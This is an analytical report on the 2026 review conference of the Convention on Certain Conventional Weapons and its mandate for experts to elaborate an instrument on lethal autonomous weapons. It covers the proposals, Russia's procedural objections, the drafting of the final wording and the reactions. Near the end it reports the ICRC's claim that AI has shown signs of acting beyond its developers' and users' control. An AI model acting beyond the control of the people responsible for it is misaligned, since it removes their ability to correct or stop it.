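Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol a year sooner, after 25 days of negotiations in 2027. In a working paper of 13 November, they argued that governments should settle the remaining issues while negotiating, without another round of discussion first, according to the Japanese news article *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The article also gives a full account of the conference's final document.

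The United States had proposed on 4 November that the GGE instead draft a non-binding instrument, finish a first version by the end of 2029 and report to the Eighth Review Conference in 2031. It argued that governments could easily revise such a text as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if armies used them properly.

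The table compares these proposals with the GGE's previous mandate and with the decision the conference took.

| Mandate | Task | Product and legal force | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous mandate (2023) | Consider and formulate | Elements of an instrument, legal force open | End of 2025 if possible, report in 2026 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | Negotiate | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
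| Peru's draft | Negotiate | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Draft | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted decision | Elaborate | Instrument, legal force open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The American argument about speed is partly right. A protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it, and the protocols on blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war each took nearly three years to reach that point. At that pace, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would bind its first members in late 2031, about two years after the first version of the American text was due. But a government can apply a protocol before it has to, and one that quickly adopts a non-binding text can abandon it just as quickly.

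The American timetable also fits poorly with an argument from speed. It allowed ten days a year until the end of 2029, or 30 days in total. Peru's draft allowed the same number of days for a complete protocol by 2028. In September the United States had said the remaining legal and technical work would need more sessions each year, but its November proposal gave the experts no more days a year than they already had.

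### The dispute over observers

The European Union (EU) has attended CCW meetings since 1995 as an observer, a status it shares with the ICRC and campaign groups. It has recently used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) traces the trouble in November to Russia's objections to these speeches.

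The dispute began the week before the conference, on 12 and 13 November, at the annual meetings on two existing CCW protocols, one on explosive remnants of war and the other on mines. Russia said it would agree to the agenda and the rules of procedure only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and in "a non-politicised manner". It also wanted an assurance that the chair would stop the whole slot if any party complained of a breach. Both meetings ended without an agenda.

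Ireland, speaking as holder of the EU Council presidency, said that Russia's conditions amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany and other EU members objected that one delegation would be taking over the conference president's powers. The United Kingdom thought that giving observers a slot at the end of the day implied they had nothing to add. The United States also objected, although it, like Russia, opposed a treaty.

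The EU had less to lose from Russia's conditions than other observers did. All 27 of its members belong to the CCW, and any of them could have made the same criticism of Russia from its own seat, an option the ICRC and the campaign groups don't have. Under the conditions, the ICRC could have commented on a draft mandate only after governments had finished discussing it for the day, and a complaint about someone else's speech could have silenced it.

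Russia also blocked the agenda of the Review Conference on the opening day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so they could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, which is the purpose of a Review Conference. They also left out the introductory part of their final declaration because they could not agree on it. The final document does not name the governments that objected.

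The parties could still agree on a mandate, because they needed only the consent of everyone present. But the dispute took up time at a five-day meeting and suggested to the other governments that Russia might be willing to let the conference fail. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has gradually shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement", and that any government can exploit this by withholding its agreement. Many other UN bodies can settle such disputes by vote.

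### From Tuesday to Saturday morning

On Tuesday, Pakistan told the conference that its decision on autonomous weapons would determine whether the convention was credible. A clear majority supported Peru's two-year plan early in the week, and about a dozen governments supported the one-year deadline, according to Løvold. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument.

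On Wednesday 18 November the ICRC intervened again. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) said that states had to act immediately to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". This wording was more demanding than "control and human judgment", which the GGE had settled for in September.

By Thursday evening, governments had put all the operative parts of Peru's draft in square brackets. The table shows the wording of the GGE's task from then on, as Løvold reports it.

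| When | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Three successive versions: a protocol; an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
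| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

"Consider and formulate" came from the 2023 mandate, so choosing that wording would have returned the GGE to its old task. Governments also argued on Thursday about the new text's purpose. The revised draft suggested that the text would mainly clarify or codify existing law (write down rules that already apply) and add new rules only "where necessary".

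Friday's "framework protocol" confused delegates because the CCW is itself a framework treaty, and it was unclear what a second framework inside it would do. It may have meant a short protocol of general duties to which states would add specific rules later. That might have suited governments that could accept a binding text but not the ICRC's bans. The idea lasted only a few hours. That afternoon, Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) quoted campaigners warning of an approaching "Oppenheimer moment", a reference to the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb.

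The version presumed to be a protocol was probably the best compromise available to supporters of a treaty. Under it, governments would not have promised to make the whole text binding, but anyone who wanted only a declaration would have had to argue for changing the plan. Once the presumption was gone, neither camp had the advantage of a plan that already favoured its position.

By two o'clock, supporters of a treaty had given up on a legally binding protocol, presumably hoping to keep the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", which were still in the text. Russia reportedly objected to both, and both were gone by half past three. Any of the supporters could have refused the final text, but the GGE would then have had no mandate.

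Published dates for the decision differ, as they did in September. 日本時事新聞 gives 20 November, the last scheduled day, but NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes negotiations that continued into the early hours of Saturday.

### What Russia accepted and refused

Delegates told one another privately that the head of Russia's delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Some suspected a tactic, since negotiators can often win concessions by citing strict orders from home. But the claim was plausible, because Russia had voted three weeks earlier against a General Assembly resolution that called for negotiations, and had said in September that the GGE "should remain a forum for discussions".

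Russia moved somewhat from that September position. It accepted a group that has to draft an instrument by a set date and advise the parties on whether to make it binding. The concession may be small, because Russia can block both the draft and the advice, but it can no longer say that the group exists only for discussion.

Accounts of the week differ on how much blame the United States deserves. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. A Swissinfo report that Ziegler reproduces names the United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Løvold blames both countries for weakening the text, but names only Russia as objecting to the two o'clock version. The United States may have been willing to accept that version once its legal force was left open, or it may have had no need to object while Russia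 was doing so.

The United States had asked for an instrument that was non-binding from the outset and a mandate lasting until 2031, and it got neither. Løvold's conclusion that Russia and the United States got what they had sought is therefore too strong for the United States, but he is right that each of them can still veto any move towards binding rules in the CCW.

### What the GGE has to produce

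In its final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, the conference decided that the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging the instrument's nature. According to 日本時事新聞, the instrument is to set out in concrete terms which principles and requirements of international humanitarian law apply to lethal autonomous weapons systems, and how to put them into practice. The GGE will consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states implement it, and whether the law needs codifying and developing.

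To "elaborate" an instrument is to draft it in full, and the word does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly approved a Russian-sponsored proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the finished treaty five years later. The CCW's 2002 mandate left open whether the result would be legally binding, and it still led to Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war. Supporters of a treaty can therefore cite a precedent for each half of the new wording. But the cybercrime committee knew it was writing a convention and the experts of 2002 knew they were negotiating, while the GGE can be sure of neither.

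The biggest change from the 2023 mandate is that the GGE must write the instrument itself. Previously, it had to formulate only "a set of elements" (CCW, 2025), which can be a list of points that governments accept separately. To write an instrument, the group must also make the points fit together and decide who must do what.

Leaving the legal force undecided will make this harder. In September the GGE lost its paragraph on manufacturing over the choice between "shall" and "should", and it will now face the same choice in nearly every paragraph. A treaty also needs provisions on how states join, when it takes effect and how they can leave, which would make no sense in guidelines.

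The GGE also has a new duty to recommend the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Previously it could finish its work without addressing this, as it did in September, but it must now try to make a recommendation by 2028. Because the group adopts its report by consensus, Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a protocol, and Austria or Brazil can block one for guidelines. If no government changes its position, the most likely result is a report that lists the options, much as the GGE's 2018 and 2019 reports did.

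A mandate to negotiate a protocol would have settled that question at the start. Governments could still have fought over every rule and refused to adopt the result, but they would have been arguing about the content of a treaty. Under the adopted mandate, the GGE also has to consider whether the law needs developing at all. A delegation could spend both years arguing that existing IHL is enough and still be within the mandate.

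The GGE will work from the elements it adopted in September, which the conference formally endorsed. They set requirements for human control and limit how armies use the weapons, but they don't include the bans that the ICRC wanted. Their description of LAWS may be somewhat broader than the chair's explanations in September suggested. According to 日本時事新聞, the description excludes a weapon only if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine both the specific target and the timing. The rules could therefore cover a munition that circles for hours in search of one chosen radar, as Brazil had wanted.

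### The timetable to 2028

The conference fixed the GGE's meetings for 2027 and the end point of its work:

- **1–5 March 2027:** the GGE's first session
- **30 August–3 September 2027:** its second session
- **10–12 November 2027:** the annual meeting of the parties, where the chair will report on progress
- **2028:** ten more days of work, followed by a report to that year's meeting of the parties, with the recommendation on legal form

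The group will have 20 days to write the instrument, after spending 30 days on the elements. This time it starts from an agreed text, but it also has to deal with the questions it left out to reach that agreement.

The conference added a full-time post to the small unit that supports the convention. It estimated the cost of a ten-day session at $348,700, so the five extra days a year in Peru's draft would have cost about $174,000. The UN is short of money, but a sum that small is unlikely to have been the main obstacle to adding them.

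If the GGE did recommend a protocol, the parties could adopt it in 2028 without waiting for the Eighth Review Conference in 2031. They adopted Protocol V at an ordinary annual meeting. Adoption would again require consensus.

### The ICRC's three requests

In June the ICRC had asked states to strengthen the GGE's draft, reaffirm the urgency of beginning negotiations, and launch negotiations on a protocol at the Review Conference. The first request had already failed in September, when the group adopted a text weaker than the draft the ICRC had reviewed.

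The ICRC had asked for a renewed call to begin negotiations, and on 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee made one. It urged the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations" on an instrument, as Løvold reports. A year earlier it had spoken only of "future negotiation". The vote was 163 to 5, with Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States against. China was among the 9 abstentions. The resolution did not specify a binding instrument, so the vote does not show that 163 governments want a treaty.

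The third request failed. The parties neither committed to negotiating nor agreed in advance that the instrument would be legally binding. They did allow the GGE to begin drafting in March 2027 without another decision, but they left the choice between a protocol and something weaker to a later meeting. The ICRC had wanted to avoid that delay.

### Reactions to the outcome

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement", according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair. On Monday the conference could not adopt an agenda, and by Saturday every party had agreed to draft an instrument. But earlier in the week, a clear majority had supported negotiating a protocol. Nakamitsu acknowledged that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty, since António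 Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had hoped for a binding deal in 2026.

The Swiss foreign ministry was even more positive, speaking of "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" in a release that Ziegler reproduces. Switzerland had presided over the conference and had reason to present it as a success. Tired negotiators told NPR that the agreement was better than nothing and proved that UN disarmament talks could still work. That is a low standard, but meeting it still meant something after a week without an agenda or rules of procedure.

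Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, complained that governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, said that states had decided it was enough "to just talk about the issue". His description omits the duty to draft an instrument and recommend its legal form. But states may still do no more than talk, because they can spend 20 days of drafting repeating the arguments they have been having since 2014.

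In October, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that left the outcome open or did not aim at a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources", as Løvold reports. No government followed this advice. Brazil was one of the seven states behind the one-year plan. Its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said after the conference that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

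The ICRC concluded that states had missed an opportunity. On 13 November, the ICRC (2026) had published its views and recommendations for the conference. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC pointed out in a working paper for the meeting that the GGE had affirmed only general principles of IHL and had not agreed on the content of any prohibitions or restrictions. The ICRC again asked for the two bans missing from the September text, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

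In its statement of 21 November, the ICRC repeated its call for a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and limits all others. It added a newer reason for urgency, saying that AI had shown signs of acting beyond the control of its developers and users. It also said that the overwhelming majority in favour of negotiations had sent a strong signal.

Three days later, on 24 November, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, addressed the UN Security Council in a debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. The ICRC published her speech under a title saying that nothing used in war should take the fighting "beyond the limits of human control". The Council has no part in the CCW's decisions, and Russia and the United States can veto Council resolutions too.
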